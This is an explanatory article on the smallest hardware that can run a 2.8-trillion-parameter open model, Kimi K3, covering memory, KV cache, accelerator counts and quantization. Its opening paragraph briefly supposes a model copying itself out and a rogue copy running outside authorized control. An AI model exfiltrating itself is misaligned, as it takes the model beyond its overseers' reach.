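# Minimum hardware to run a frontier-scale AI model outside a data center

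## What running a large model involves and what "minimum" can mean

The minimum hardware for a frontier-scale AI model is the smallest combination of chips, memory and electric power needed to run one of the largest language models. "Frontier-scale" means the size of the strongest models of the time, which in late 2026 is about a trillion parameters or more. Companies normally run such models in data centers, for very large numbers of customers at once. But anyone can download an open-weight model and try to run it elsewhere, and a closed model could end up elsewhere if somebody stole it or if it copied itself out. The minimum therefore matters to people who want a private model and to people who worry about a rogue copy, meaning one running outside anyone's authorized control.

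A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text. Training sets the parameters' values, which then stay fixed. The full set, stored as files, is called the model's weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a good running example because its size and design are public. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3*, describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr.

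A model takes in and produces text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to the model card on the *Kimi K3* page of Hugging Face, the main site where developers share model files.

### From prompt to answer

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Suppose a user sends K3 a 500-word question. Software splits the question into perhaps 650 tokens and looks up a row of 7,168 numbers to represent each one. The rows then pass through 93 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each row separately. After the last layer, the program turns the final row into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

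Running the model involves two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill processes the prompt, whose tokens are all known in advance, so the hardware can run many of them through a layer together. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, whose page *Kimi K3* reproduces that model's configuration, has also described how K3's attention code handles the prompt in chunks. Decode generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. A thousand-token answer therefore takes about a thousand successive passes through all 93 layers. To avoid recomputing everything on each pass, the software keeps intermediate results from the earlier text in the KV cache, which needs memory on top of the weights.

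Prefill and decode strain hardware in different ways. Processing a long prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, but they are mostly idle during decode for a single user. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from LMSYS, the group behind one of the main programs for serving models, describes single-user decode as limited by delays and by launching hundreds of tiny operations, rather than by arithmetic. Large operators often run prefill and decode on separate machines for this reason.

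K3 also generates more text than its final answers suggest, because it always writes out its reasoning first. A two-line reply can take thousands of tokens, which matters a great deal on slow hardware. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another serving program, warns that when the model scores badly on a test, the cause is usually that an answer hit the length limit before it finished.

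### Total and active parameters

K3 is a mixture of experts. In all but one of its layers, the feed-forward step is split among 896 small networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the routing. A router turns the token's 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, one per expert, adds an expert-specific correction to each score, and selects the top 16. Those 16 experts process a version of the token compressed to half its length, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. Two additional "shared" experts process every token.

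Nearly all of K3's parameters are in its experts, as the published dimensions show. Each expert holds three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters, so the 896 experts in each of 92 layers hold 2.72 trillion in total. The 16 experts chosen in each layer account for about 49 billion active parameters. Attention, the shared experts and the remaining parts add roughly 55 billion that are used for every token, which brings the active total to 104 billion. This agrees with genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, which takes figures of 104.2 billion active and 2.78 trillion total parameters from Moonshot's own document. Only 16 of 896 experts, or under 2 percent, are chosen in each layer, but K3 uses nearly 4 percent of its parameters per token because about half of the active ones are outside the chosen experts.

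The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but every layer selects its own 16 experts and the selection changes from one token to the next, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to be quickly accessible. SQLite Cloud, which built an engine called WASTE for running K3 on small machines, reported in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face repository that about a third of the experts carried over between tokens in a much smaller model of the same family. The developers expect less overlap in K3, whose experts are more finely divided.

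The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token needs. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so K3 needs about 200 billion operations per token, while a model of the same size without experts would need 5.6 trillion. The number of bytes the processor must read per token falls similarly. According to ifanr, the design reduces the computing at each step without turning a 2.8-trillion-parameter model into a 104-billion-parameter one.

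### Accelerators, nodes and server rooms

An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, usually a GPU. Its most important feature for large models is the memory mounted right beside the processor, which delivers data hundreds of times faster than a good disk. Even the 2026 accelerators with the most memory hold only a few hundred gigabytes each, so K3 has to be spread over several.

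The usual unit is the node, a single server that typically has eight accelerators joined by fast links. One way to divide K3 over eight accelerators is to give each one 112 of the 896 experts in every layer; with sixteen, each holds 56. vLLM reports that the model "can barely fit" in one node of eight Nvidia B300s, and that it needs sixteen of the slightly older B200s, or two nodes. A rack is a cabinet that holds several servers. In some recent designs, a shared fast network connects 72 accelerators, so the whole rack works almost like one machine.

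Power and cooling separate a server room from a data center. A data center draws megawatts and has its own electrical and cooling plant. A server room is in an ordinary building without such a plant, and has a few racks at most and tens of kilowatts of power. Nearly all the power a computer draws becomes heat, so a room can reach the limit of its air conditioning before that of its wiring. The Chinese columnist 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that 64 top accelerator cards draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load. That works out to 700 watts a card, which leaves nothing for the other processors, the fans or the cooling. Sixty-four accelerators are therefore near the limit of what a server room could support, while a single node of eight is well within it.

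### Training against inference

Running a frontier model takes far less hardware than training one, which companies do on thousands of accelerators. For example, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot's earlier model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, by the usual rule, against two for inference. That makes roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations for the main training run. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 6.4 × 10¹³. One training run therefore equals the arithmetic of nearly fifty billion answers. Take an accelerator that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a round figure assumed for illustration. Alone, it would need well over two centuries to train K2, while the arithmetic of the answer would occupy it for about a sixth of a second. (The real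 answer takes longer, since the chip spends most of its time fetching weights.)

Training that would take two centuries on one such accelerator takes three months on about a thousand, so the size of a training cluster depends mostly on the deadline. Storage sets the minimum for inference, because the weights must be where the processor can access them. Serving millions of customers also takes a huge fleet, but the fleet consists of many copies of the same modest installation, and one installation is enough to run a single copy of the model.

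### Four minimums

"Minimum" can refer to at least four thresholds: the weights fit in memory, the model produces tokens at any speed, it runs at a useful speed, or an operator can keep it running for months. Some cases show that each threshold is not always harder to meet than the one before it.

One meaning of "minimum" is enough memory to hold the model. ifanr divides K3's 1.56 terabytes by the 64 gigabytes of a well-equipped Mac mini and gets 25 machines, plus a few more for the operating systems and the text being processed. Together they could hold K3 but would be of little use for running it, because their memories stay separate and they lack the fast links that accelerators use to exchange results at every layer.

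A laptop can run a model whose weights far exceed its memory by leaving the experts on disk and reading in only those that each token needs. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, reported experiments that ran a trillion-parameter model on a MacBook with 96 gigabytes of memory and a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone. The WASTE engine runs K3 on a laptop this way. In the discussion on Moonshot AI's repository, its developers report 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second on a 64-gigabyte MacBook Pro and a minimum requirement of about 29 gigabytes of memory. The engine reads roughly 17 gigabytes from disk or its cache for every token. It keeps every expert but stores them at lower precision than Moonshot does, which loses some accuracy.

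An answer of 10,000 tokens, including reasoning, would take that laptop more than eight hours. vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for a single user on eight current Nvidia accelerators, which would produce the same answer in a minute and a half. How much speed is enough depends on the job. A developer who posts on Hacker News as Argonautlabs got K3 to one token per second on a 128-gigabyte MacBook with three external drives. The developer agrees that this is too slow for chat, but it is fast enough for the unattended reports the machine writes for 30 to 40 minutes each morning. It would be too slow for the long coding sessions that Moonshot advertises. The same laptop needs more than six minutes to process a 512-token prompt. At that rate, a 200,000-token code base would take about 41 hours before the first word of an answer appeared. For that kind of work, the laptops are too slow by a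 factor of a hundred or more.

Keeping a model running for months is a separate requirement, and speed tests are little help in judging whether a system can meet it. The benchmark behind vLLM's fastest single-user figures consists of ten prompts with about 1,500 tokens of output each, less than a minute of writing. A single node of eight B300s fits the weights and runs them fast, but the model barely fits. If one accelerator fails, the other seven don't have enough spare memory to take over its eighth of the model, so the model stops running until someone replaces the part. An operator who can't accept that needs a second node or a stock of spares, along with steady power, working cooling and a person with access to the room. A slow laptop that somebody keeps plugged in might run for longer than an expensive node that nobody can repair. The software also needs maintenance. vLLM's setup guide,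 *Kimi K3*, calls for particular driver versions and advises users to check the model's tool calls and retry malformed ones.

### Why published requirements disagree

Published hardware requirements for K3 differ by a factor of fifty in memory alone. Most are reasonable answers to different questions. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, lists two of these figures in its *Kimi K3* guide, one for its smallest version and one for the full-precision weights.

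| Stated requirement for Kimi K3 | Where it comes from | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| 29 GB of memory and about 1 TB of disk | WASTE's developers, on Moonshot AI's repository | A token every three seconds |
| 610 GB of memory | Unsloth | The most heavily compressed version fits |
| 1.6 TB of memory | Unsloth | The weights fit without loss |
| 8 B300 or 16 B200 accelerators | vLLM | Useful speed, for a limited number of users |
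| 64 or more accelerators | Moonshot AI | Efficient service to many users |

Even one publisher can use two definitions of the minimum. For the older Kimi K2, Unsloth asked only for a combined 247 gigabytes of disk space and memory, which a cheap computer with a big disk would have. For K3, its rule of thumb is that memory alone should match the file size, though it notes that less will work much more slowly. An uploader of compressed K3 files on Hugging Face is stricter, writing that the whole file, at least 540 gigabytes, must fit in fast memory, which rules out laptops. WASTE has shown that the model can produce tokens without meeting this requirement, but the uploader is right if "run" means answering at a pace that a person would sit and wait for.

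The figure of 64 accelerators has probably caused the most confusion. Moonshot AI recommends it for efficiency, because a large group of closely linked accelerators can process many requests together and read the weights once for all of them. 快刀青衣 treated the recommendation as a minimum and estimated that the hardware would cost more than 17 million yuan. However, vLLM had published a command two days earlier that starts the same model on eight accelerators.

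## Memory for the weights and for the text in progress

For a single user, the weights take up most of the memory a model needs. The rest goes to the stored results from the text in progress and to the temporary numbers the program produces as it runs. The size of the weights follows from a simple formula:

bytes of weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

With Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, this gives 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits, 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

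Moonshot AI released K3 only in a mostly 4-bit format. The model card on Hugging Face describes "quantization-aware training" from the fine-tuning stage onward, which means that the weights were rounded to 4 bits during the later part of training, so the model learned to work with the rounded values. Four bits is therefore K3's native precision, and the 1.56-terabyte download is the complete model. The formula also helps identify builds compressed below 4 bits. A K3 download of about 600 gigabytes works out to 1.7 bits per parameter, so it can't be the native weights, even if a guide presents it that way.

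### Why K3 takes 1.56 terabytes and not 1.4

The download is larger than the formula suggests for two reasons, and each adds about 85 gigabytes.

K3's 4-bit number format, MXFP4, uses 4.25 bits per weight. A 4-bit number can have only sixteen values, too few for weights that range from very small to fairly large, so MXFP4 puts the weights in groups of 32 and gives each group a scale, an 8-bit number that multiplies all 32 weights. The scale adds 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25 bits per weight.

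K3's published dimensions give 2.723 trillion parameters in its experts, which take up 1,446.456 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each. The chipmaker AMD (2026) added up the sizes of all 497,220 tables of numbers in the download and got the same figure for the experts.

The other reason is that some weights are not quantized to 4 bits. In the configuration file that SemiAnalysis reproduces, the attention layers, the shared experts and several smaller parts stay at 16 bits. In AMD's breakdown, attention takes up 72 gigabytes, the shared experts 24 and the smaller parts about 18. Together they hold 2 percent of K3's parameters but take up 7 percent of its bytes.

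The 2.78 trillion parameters take up 1,390 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The scales add 85 gigabytes, and the extra 12 bits for each parameter in the exempted parts add another 86. The total is 1,561 gigabytes, which is the size of the download.

### The KV cache in ordinary attention

The text in progress needs memory because attention uses every earlier token to process the newest one. In each layer, the program computes three short lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into attention weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the earlier tokens' values. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache.

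A model does this many times in parallel within each layer, in units called heads, which have their own keys and values. For ordinary attention, the size of the cache is:

bytes of KV cache = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because every head stores both a key and a value. (In many models several heads share one set of keys and values, and then only the distinct sets count.)

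K3 has 96 heads with 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, the keys and values in ordinary attention would need 49,152 bytes per token in each layer. LMSYS, which develops the serving program SGLang, calculates the same figure. Over 93 layers, that is 4.6 megabytes per token. A text of 1,048,576 tokens, the most K3 accepts, would need 4.8 terabytes, three times as much as the weights.

### How K3 shrinks the cache

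K3 avoids this with two other kinds of attention. In 24 of its layers it uses multi-head latent attention, or MLA, which compresses what a layer stores about a token into a single list of 576 numbers. All 96 heads share the list, and each derives its own keys and values from it. The list takes 1,152 bytes per token per layer instead of 49,152, about 43 times less. A full-length text would still need about 112 gigabytes if all 93 layers worked this way.

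The other 69 layers store nothing per token. They use Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, in which each head has one table of 128 by 128 numbers, called a recurrent state, and every new token modifies the table. SGLang's developers illustrate the difficulty with a text that first places a man in Beijing and later has him move to Shanghai. If the layer simply added each new fact to the table, a later lookup of the man's city would return a blend of the two. KDA instead looks up what the table already returns for the token's key and writes only a correction. It also fades older contents, by an amount it computes separately for each row. In symbols, the table S changes with each token as follows:

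S(new) = (I − β k kᵀ) · Diag(α) · S(old) + β k vᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, α holds the fading factors (between 0 and 1), β sets how far the new value replaces the old one, and I is the identity matrix.

A fixed-size table can't store everything. Two facts stay fully separate only if their keys are perpendicular, and a 128-dimensional space has at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions. Once a head has stored more than 128 facts, they start to interfere with one another. K3 therefore still needs its 24 MLA layers, which keep a record of every token and can look up an exact detail from far back in the text.

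The recurrent state holds 69 × 96 × 128 × 128 numbers, which take up 434 megabytes at 4 bytes each, and a small buffer for the last few tokens adds 15 megabytes. This total doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Only the MLA layers' cache grows, by 24 × 1,152 = 27,648 bytes per token. The comparison below assumes 2 bytes per number in both caches and counts one copy of everything.

| Length of text | Ordinary attention in all 93 layers | K3's actual design |
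|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 46 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 200,000 tokens | 914 GB | 6 GB |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 4.8 TB | 29 GB |

Storing the cache at one byte per number halves the growing part, so the longest text needs about 15 gigabytes. AMD's estimate assumes this. (Its table prints a formula with two bytes per number, but the result of 14.496 gigabytes is correct for one.)

For short texts, the recurrent state uses more memory than an MLA cache. One KDA layer's state takes as much memory as an MLA layer's cache for about 5,500 tokens, which fits vLLM's description of "a few thousand tokens".

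KDA also makes it harder to reuse earlier work. With an ordinary cache, a second request that begins with the same text can use the stored keys and values up to the point where the two texts diverge. A recurrent state keeps no such record, because each token overwrites it. To resume from an earlier point, vLLM needs a copy of the state from exactly that point. Saving a copy about every 32,000 tokens, vLLM's example interval, would add 32 copies totaling about 14 gigabytes for a full-length text. LMSYS reports that its software sets aside at least four state-sized slots for each running request, or 1.7 gigabytes across a node. A single user can save this memory by switching reuse off, but the machine then has to process the whole conversation again at every turn.

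### Duplicates, temporary numbers and overhead

The memory a node needs also depends on how the software divides the model. The usual method on a single node is tensor parallelism, which gives each accelerator a slice of every layer. Splitting 1,561 gigabytes evenly across eight accelerators would put 195 gigabytes on each, but AMD found that each of its eight loads 205 gigabytes, because every accelerator needs a copy of some of the smaller tables.

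Tensor parallelism is more wasteful with the cache. It normally splits a cache by giving each accelerator some of the heads, but in K3's MLA layers all the heads share one list, so every accelerator keeps the whole cache. A full-length text at one byte per number then takes 14.5 gigabytes on each accelerator, or 116 gigabytes across the node. LMSYS describes a way of avoiding this duplication by storing only every eighth token on each accelerator. The accelerators then have to exchange partial results once in each MLA layer, but the same memory holds 7.9 times as much text.

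Activations are the temporary numbers that pass from layer to layer. Their memory use matters mainly during prefill. AMD puts the main component at 0.94 gigabytes per accelerator for a chunk of 8,192 tokens. Smaller chunks need proportionally less, and a single token needs a negligible amount.

AMD estimates that the weights, the cache for one full-length text and these activations take up 71 percent of the memory of its MI355X accelerator. The remaining 29 percent has to cover everything the estimate leaves out, including working space for the calculations, communication buffers, rearranged copies of weights and memory lost to fragmentation. These are hard to predict, and a shortage of a few gigabytes can stop the model from starting. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a page of tested settings, describes an automatic tuning step that needs an extra 2.9 gigabytes. If the server has already claimed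 92 percent of each accelerator's memory, the step runs out of memory and the other accelerators hang. The settings that vLLM and AMD publish let the server claim between 88 and 93 percent, so a sensible plan uses no more than about nine-tenths of the advertised memory.

AMD calculated the full-length case but did not run it. It tested at most 64 texts at once, each up to 16,384 tokens long. At that maximum length, 64 texts total 1,048,576 tokens, so their MLA cache is as large as that of one full-length text. But each text needs its own recurrent state, which takes 3.5 gigabytes per accelerator for 64 texts, compared with 54 megabytes for one. vLLM's newer settings allow the full length on nodes of eight MI355Xs.

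### From bytes to accelerators

Dividing 1,561 gigabytes by the memory of one accelerator gives the smallest number that could hold the weights. The smallest documented setups are larger.

| Accelerator | Memory each | Needed for the weights alone | Smallest documented setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (vLLM) |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (AMD and vLLM) |
| Nvidia B200 | about 180 GB | 9 | 16 (vLLM) |
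| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 (a user's report) |

The B300's memory figure comes from a user's post on Moonshot AI's repository, and the H200 setup comes from another user's deployment report on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*.

The two counts differ mostly because servers usually come with eight accelerators, so the practical choice is between eight and sixteen. Eight B200s hold about 1.44 terabytes, only 8 percent less than the weights need, but the operator must still add a whole second node. The older H200 has less memory and also needs only two nodes.

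Tensor parallelism has to divide K3's 96 heads evenly, so it works with six or eight accelerators but not seven. If one B300 in an eight-accelerator node fails, the other seven still have about 2 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights, so the immediate obstacle is the uneven split of heads. The operator could in principle restart the model with whole layers assigned to each of the seven. LMSYS already divides K3 by layers for prefill, though over eight accelerators.

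vLLM's remark that K3 "can barely fit" on eight B300s seems to conflict with AMD's, which sees "substantial per-GPU headroom" on eight MI355Xs with about the same memory. They probably have different uses in mind. Eight B300s have some 740 gigabytes left after one copy of the weights, which is plenty for one person with even the longest text. vLLM makes its remark in a passage about serving many people, where the duplicated caches use up that space quickly.

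### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, not as a minimum. In its announcement, the company asks for "supernode configurations", meaning large groups of accelerators joined by very fast links.

The announcement doesn't specify who benefits from the extra efficiency, but a single user would gain very little. Running vLLM on sixteen accelerators instead of eight raised the speed for one user by only 6 percent, to 118 tokens per second.

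A service with thousands of users gains much more, because it saves memory as well as sharing each reading of the weights among many requests. If an operator runs 64 B300s as eight separate nodes with ordinary tensor parallelism, each node stores its own copy of the experts, and each accelerator has about 83 gigabytes left for conversations. If all 64 work as one group, they share a single copy of the experts, which takes 23 gigabytes on each accelerator. Each then has room for a full copy of the remaining 114 gigabytes of weights, with about 151 gigabytes still free. Each accelerator can also handle its own conversations from start to finish, so no cache needs duplicating.

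With caches stored at one byte per number, the eight separate nodes can hold about 460 conversations of 100,000 tokens at a time, and the single group can hold about 5,300. The separate nodes could hold about 2,900 if they used LMSYS's method of taking turns with tokens. These figures leave out overhead, so the real numbers would be lower, but the large group would still hold more.

vLLM's settings page recommends several nodes "for real production traffic". One of its setups for busy servers also reserves 2.4 terabytes of ordinary memory for saved caches, about 1.5 times as much as the weights take. Someone who runs K3 privately can do without the extra nodes and the reserved memory.

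### Other large open-weight models

The same formula gives a first estimate for any model whose parameter count is public. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the closest relative of K3, in November 2026. It also has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* gives 1.6 trillion parameters each for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The older Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The sizes below are calculated from these counts and are not download sizes. The last column assumes every weight is in K3's 4.25-bit format.

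| Model | Total parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.5 TB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.85 TB |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.85 TB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2.0 TB | 1.0 TB | 0.53 TB |

The number format can matter as much as the parameter count. A node of eight B300s has 2.3 terabytes of memory, so it can hold a 1.6-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, but a 2.8-trillion-parameter model fits only at about 4 bits.

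The memory K3.1 Pro needs depends on the format of its weights. 问舟 estimates that running it locally takes at least 1.4 terabytes, but that figure simply multiplies the parameter count by 4 bits, a method that gave a result 160 gigabytes too low for K3. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page has the label "8-bit precision". If that described all the weights, the model would need 2.8 terabytes and a second node. But the label may only reflect how the files pack two 4-bit numbers into each 8-bit byte, so it is weak evidence that K3.1 Pro needs more memory than K3. The total file size is a much safer guide than either the label or the parameter count.

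K3.1 Pro may also need a different amount of memory for text. 问舟 reports that Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse attention, which uses only part of the earlier text for each token, to reduce the computation needed for long texts. The hardware therefore reads less of the cache for each new token, but it may still have to store just as much, because the model may need the skipped parts for later tokens.

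## Storing the weights in fewer bits

Anyone who lacks 1.56 terabytes of fast memory can round K3's weights further. Small companies and hobbyists have published K3 files of 861, 594 and 330 gigabytes, and people have run them and got fluent text. But fluency is weak evidence of ability, and it is much harder to establish how much of K3's skill each file keeps.

### Rounding a block of eight weights

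Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few permitted values. K3's 4-bit format permits 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Most weights are much smaller than 6, so the program first divides each block of weights by a scale. The simplest choice of scale turns the block's largest weight into 6. In the made-up block below, the largest weight is 0.60, so the scale is 0.1. The program then rounds each result to the nearest permitted value and stores its 4-bit code. To use a weight, it multiplies the stored value by the scale.

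| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Nearest permitted value | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.48 | −4.8 | −4 | −0.40 | +0.08 |
| 0.22 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.01 |
| −0.27 | −2.7 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |

The weight −0.48 has the largest error because the format has no values between 4 and 6. Across the block, the root-mean-square error is 10 percent of the root-mean-square weight.

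One large weight can make the other weights in its block less precise. If the last weight were 6.0, the scale would have to be 1, and four of the other seven weights would round to zero. Formats keep their blocks small so that an outlier affects few other weights.

With 2 bits, each weight can take only four values, for example −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The weights 0.05 and 0.31 both become 0.2, and the error for the block rises to 30 percent.

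A rounding error changes the result more when the weight multiplies large inputs. Good quantization programs therefore start with a calibration step, in which they run the model on sample text and record how large the inputs to each weight are. They then round the weights with large inputs most carefully.

### Block formats at 4 bits and below

MXFP4 scales must be powers of two. The usual rule gives the example block a scale of 0.125 instead of 0.1, so 0.60 becomes 4.8, rounds to 4 and decodes to 0.50. The block's error rises from 10 to 14 percent. Nvidia's rival format, NVFP4, allows finer scales and uses one for every 16 weights instead of every 32, which raises storage from 4.25 to 4.5 bits per weight. Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, converted the experts of Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter relative of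 K3, to NVFP4. The model kept 99.4 percent of its average score on six standard tests.

Below 2 bits per weight, rounding weights one at a time is no longer worthwhile. The 1-bit format IQ1_S divides the weights into groups of eight and stores, for each group, the number of the closest match in a list of 2,048 patterns. That number takes 11 bits, and with the scales the total is 1.5625 bits per weight. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* guide describes versions that use fewer bits, the smallest of which has a list of 256 patterns and needs 1.1875 bits per weight.

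### Training with the rounding switched on

Rounding works better if the model was trained with rounded weights. In quantization-aware training, the program keeps a precise copy of every weight but computes the model's output from values rounded to 4 bits. It then calculates how to change the weights to reduce the error in the output. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so this calculation would show no benefit from any small change. The program usually gets around this by ignoring the rounding in this one step and applying the correction to the precise copy. After many small corrections, the rounded weight moves to the next permitted value. At the end of training, the developer discards the precise copy and releases the rounded weights.

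Google's 4-bit Gemma 3 models, trained this way, scored almost as well as the 16-bit versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Unsloth measured 67.07 percent for the 4-bit version of the 12-billion-parameter model and 67.15 percent for the 16-bit one. The 27-billion-parameter model lost a little more, scoring 70.64 percent at 4 bits and 71.5 percent at 16.

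The drawback is that compressing such a model again introduces new error. Its weights already sit exactly on one set of permitted values, and switching to a different set moves nearly all of them, even with just as many bits. DeepSeek trained the experts of V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, in MXFP4. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4* guide reports that converting them to Q4_K, another 4-bit format, introduces an error of about 5 percent and makes the file slightly larger. Converting them to a 2-bit format introduces an error of more than 30 percent, similar to that in the example block. Small mistakes in setting the scale can also add error. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* guide credits a developer called jukofyork with noticing that the standard conversion divided each block's largest weight by 8, while that model's own format uses 7. Correcting this reduced the error from 1.8 percent to almost nothing.

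### Keeping sensitive parts precise

Moonshot left K3's attention layers and shared experts at 16 bits, and a test on another model suggests why. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) applied MXFP4 to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters, not counting a large lookup table. Quantizing only the routed experts, which hold nearly all of those parameters, lowered the prediction error by 0.9 percent, a negligible change. Extending the format to the attention layers and the shared expert raised the error by 11.8 percent. Those parts process every token, so their errors affect everything the model writes, and they are so small that compressing them saves very little memory.

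Experts also differ in how many bits they need. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) compressed the older Mixtral 8x7B to 13.1 gigabytes in two ways. With 2 bits for every expert, the average score on eight tests fell from 72.7 to 58.7. With more bits for some experts and fewer for others, it fell to 62.6, which avoided more than a quarter of the loss without making the file larger.

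Unsloth calls its mixed builds "dynamic". It says its 1-bit builds keep the important layers at 8 or 16 bits and store the others at 1 to 6 bits. The bit count in a build's name is that of the narrowest format in the file, so the average is always higher.

### Why a 4-bit release has less to give up

Publishers often advertise how much smaller their files are than the original, but the percentage depends heavily on how many bits per weight the developer used when releasing the model.

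| Model | Format of the release | Size of the release | Unsloth's "1-bit" build | Bits per parameter left | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 16 bits | 4.9 TB | 508 GB | 1.7 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 bits | 671 GB | 192 GB | 2.3 | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | mostly 4 bits | 1.56 TB | 594 GB | 1.7 | 62% |

The Qwen and Kimi builds end up with the same number of bits per parameter, but Qwen's saving is larger because its developer published 16-bit weights. Going from 16 bits to 4 usually lowers scores on standard tests by about a point and saves three quarters of the memory. Moonshot already released Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights and trained the model to work with them, so any further saving has to remove bits that the model was trained to use. Kimi K2.6, another 4-bit release, shrinks by only 43 percent in the 2-bit version that Unsloth recommends.

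### What Unsloth measured on K3

Unsloth compared its K3 builds with the full model on three measures. Each is calculated one token at a time, with both models given the same preceding text.

Top-choice agreement is the share of positions at which the compressed model ranks the same token first as the full model.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the text that actually follows. If the model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

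perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that always splits its probability evenly between the correct token and one other has a perplexity of 2. One divided by the perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens.

KL divergence compares the probabilities the two models assign to every possible token. At each position it adds up p × ln(p ÷ q) over all these tokens, where p is the full model's probability and q is the compressed model's. Zero means the predictions are identical. Unsloth prefers it to perplexity because a compressed model can get worse on some tokens and better on others by chance, and these changes cancel out in perplexity's average.

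| Size | Bits per parameter | Agreement | KL divergence | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 0.56 | 2.58 | 39% |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 81.2% | 0.48 | 2.36 | 42% |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 0.38 | 2.13 | 47% |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.18 | 1.74 | 58% |
| 1,510 GB | 4.3 | not given | not given | 1.46 | 69% |
| 1,560 GB | 4.5 | lossless | lossless | 1.46 | 69% |

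The bits and the probabilities in the last column are calculated from Unsloth's sizes and perplexities. The 1,510-gigabyte build stores the experts' weights exactly and rounds some of the other parts to 8 bits, with no visible effect on perplexity.

An agreement rate of 90 percent is hard to judge on its own. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rounding only the 4 percent of parameters that are outside the experts to 8 bits lowered agreement to 96.3 percent, although perplexity hardly changed. Many disagreements are harmless because the two candidates, such as "but" and "however", are nearly equally likely. At 79 percent agreement, the disagreements clearly go beyond such cases, because the probability of the correct token has dropped from 69 to 39 percent.

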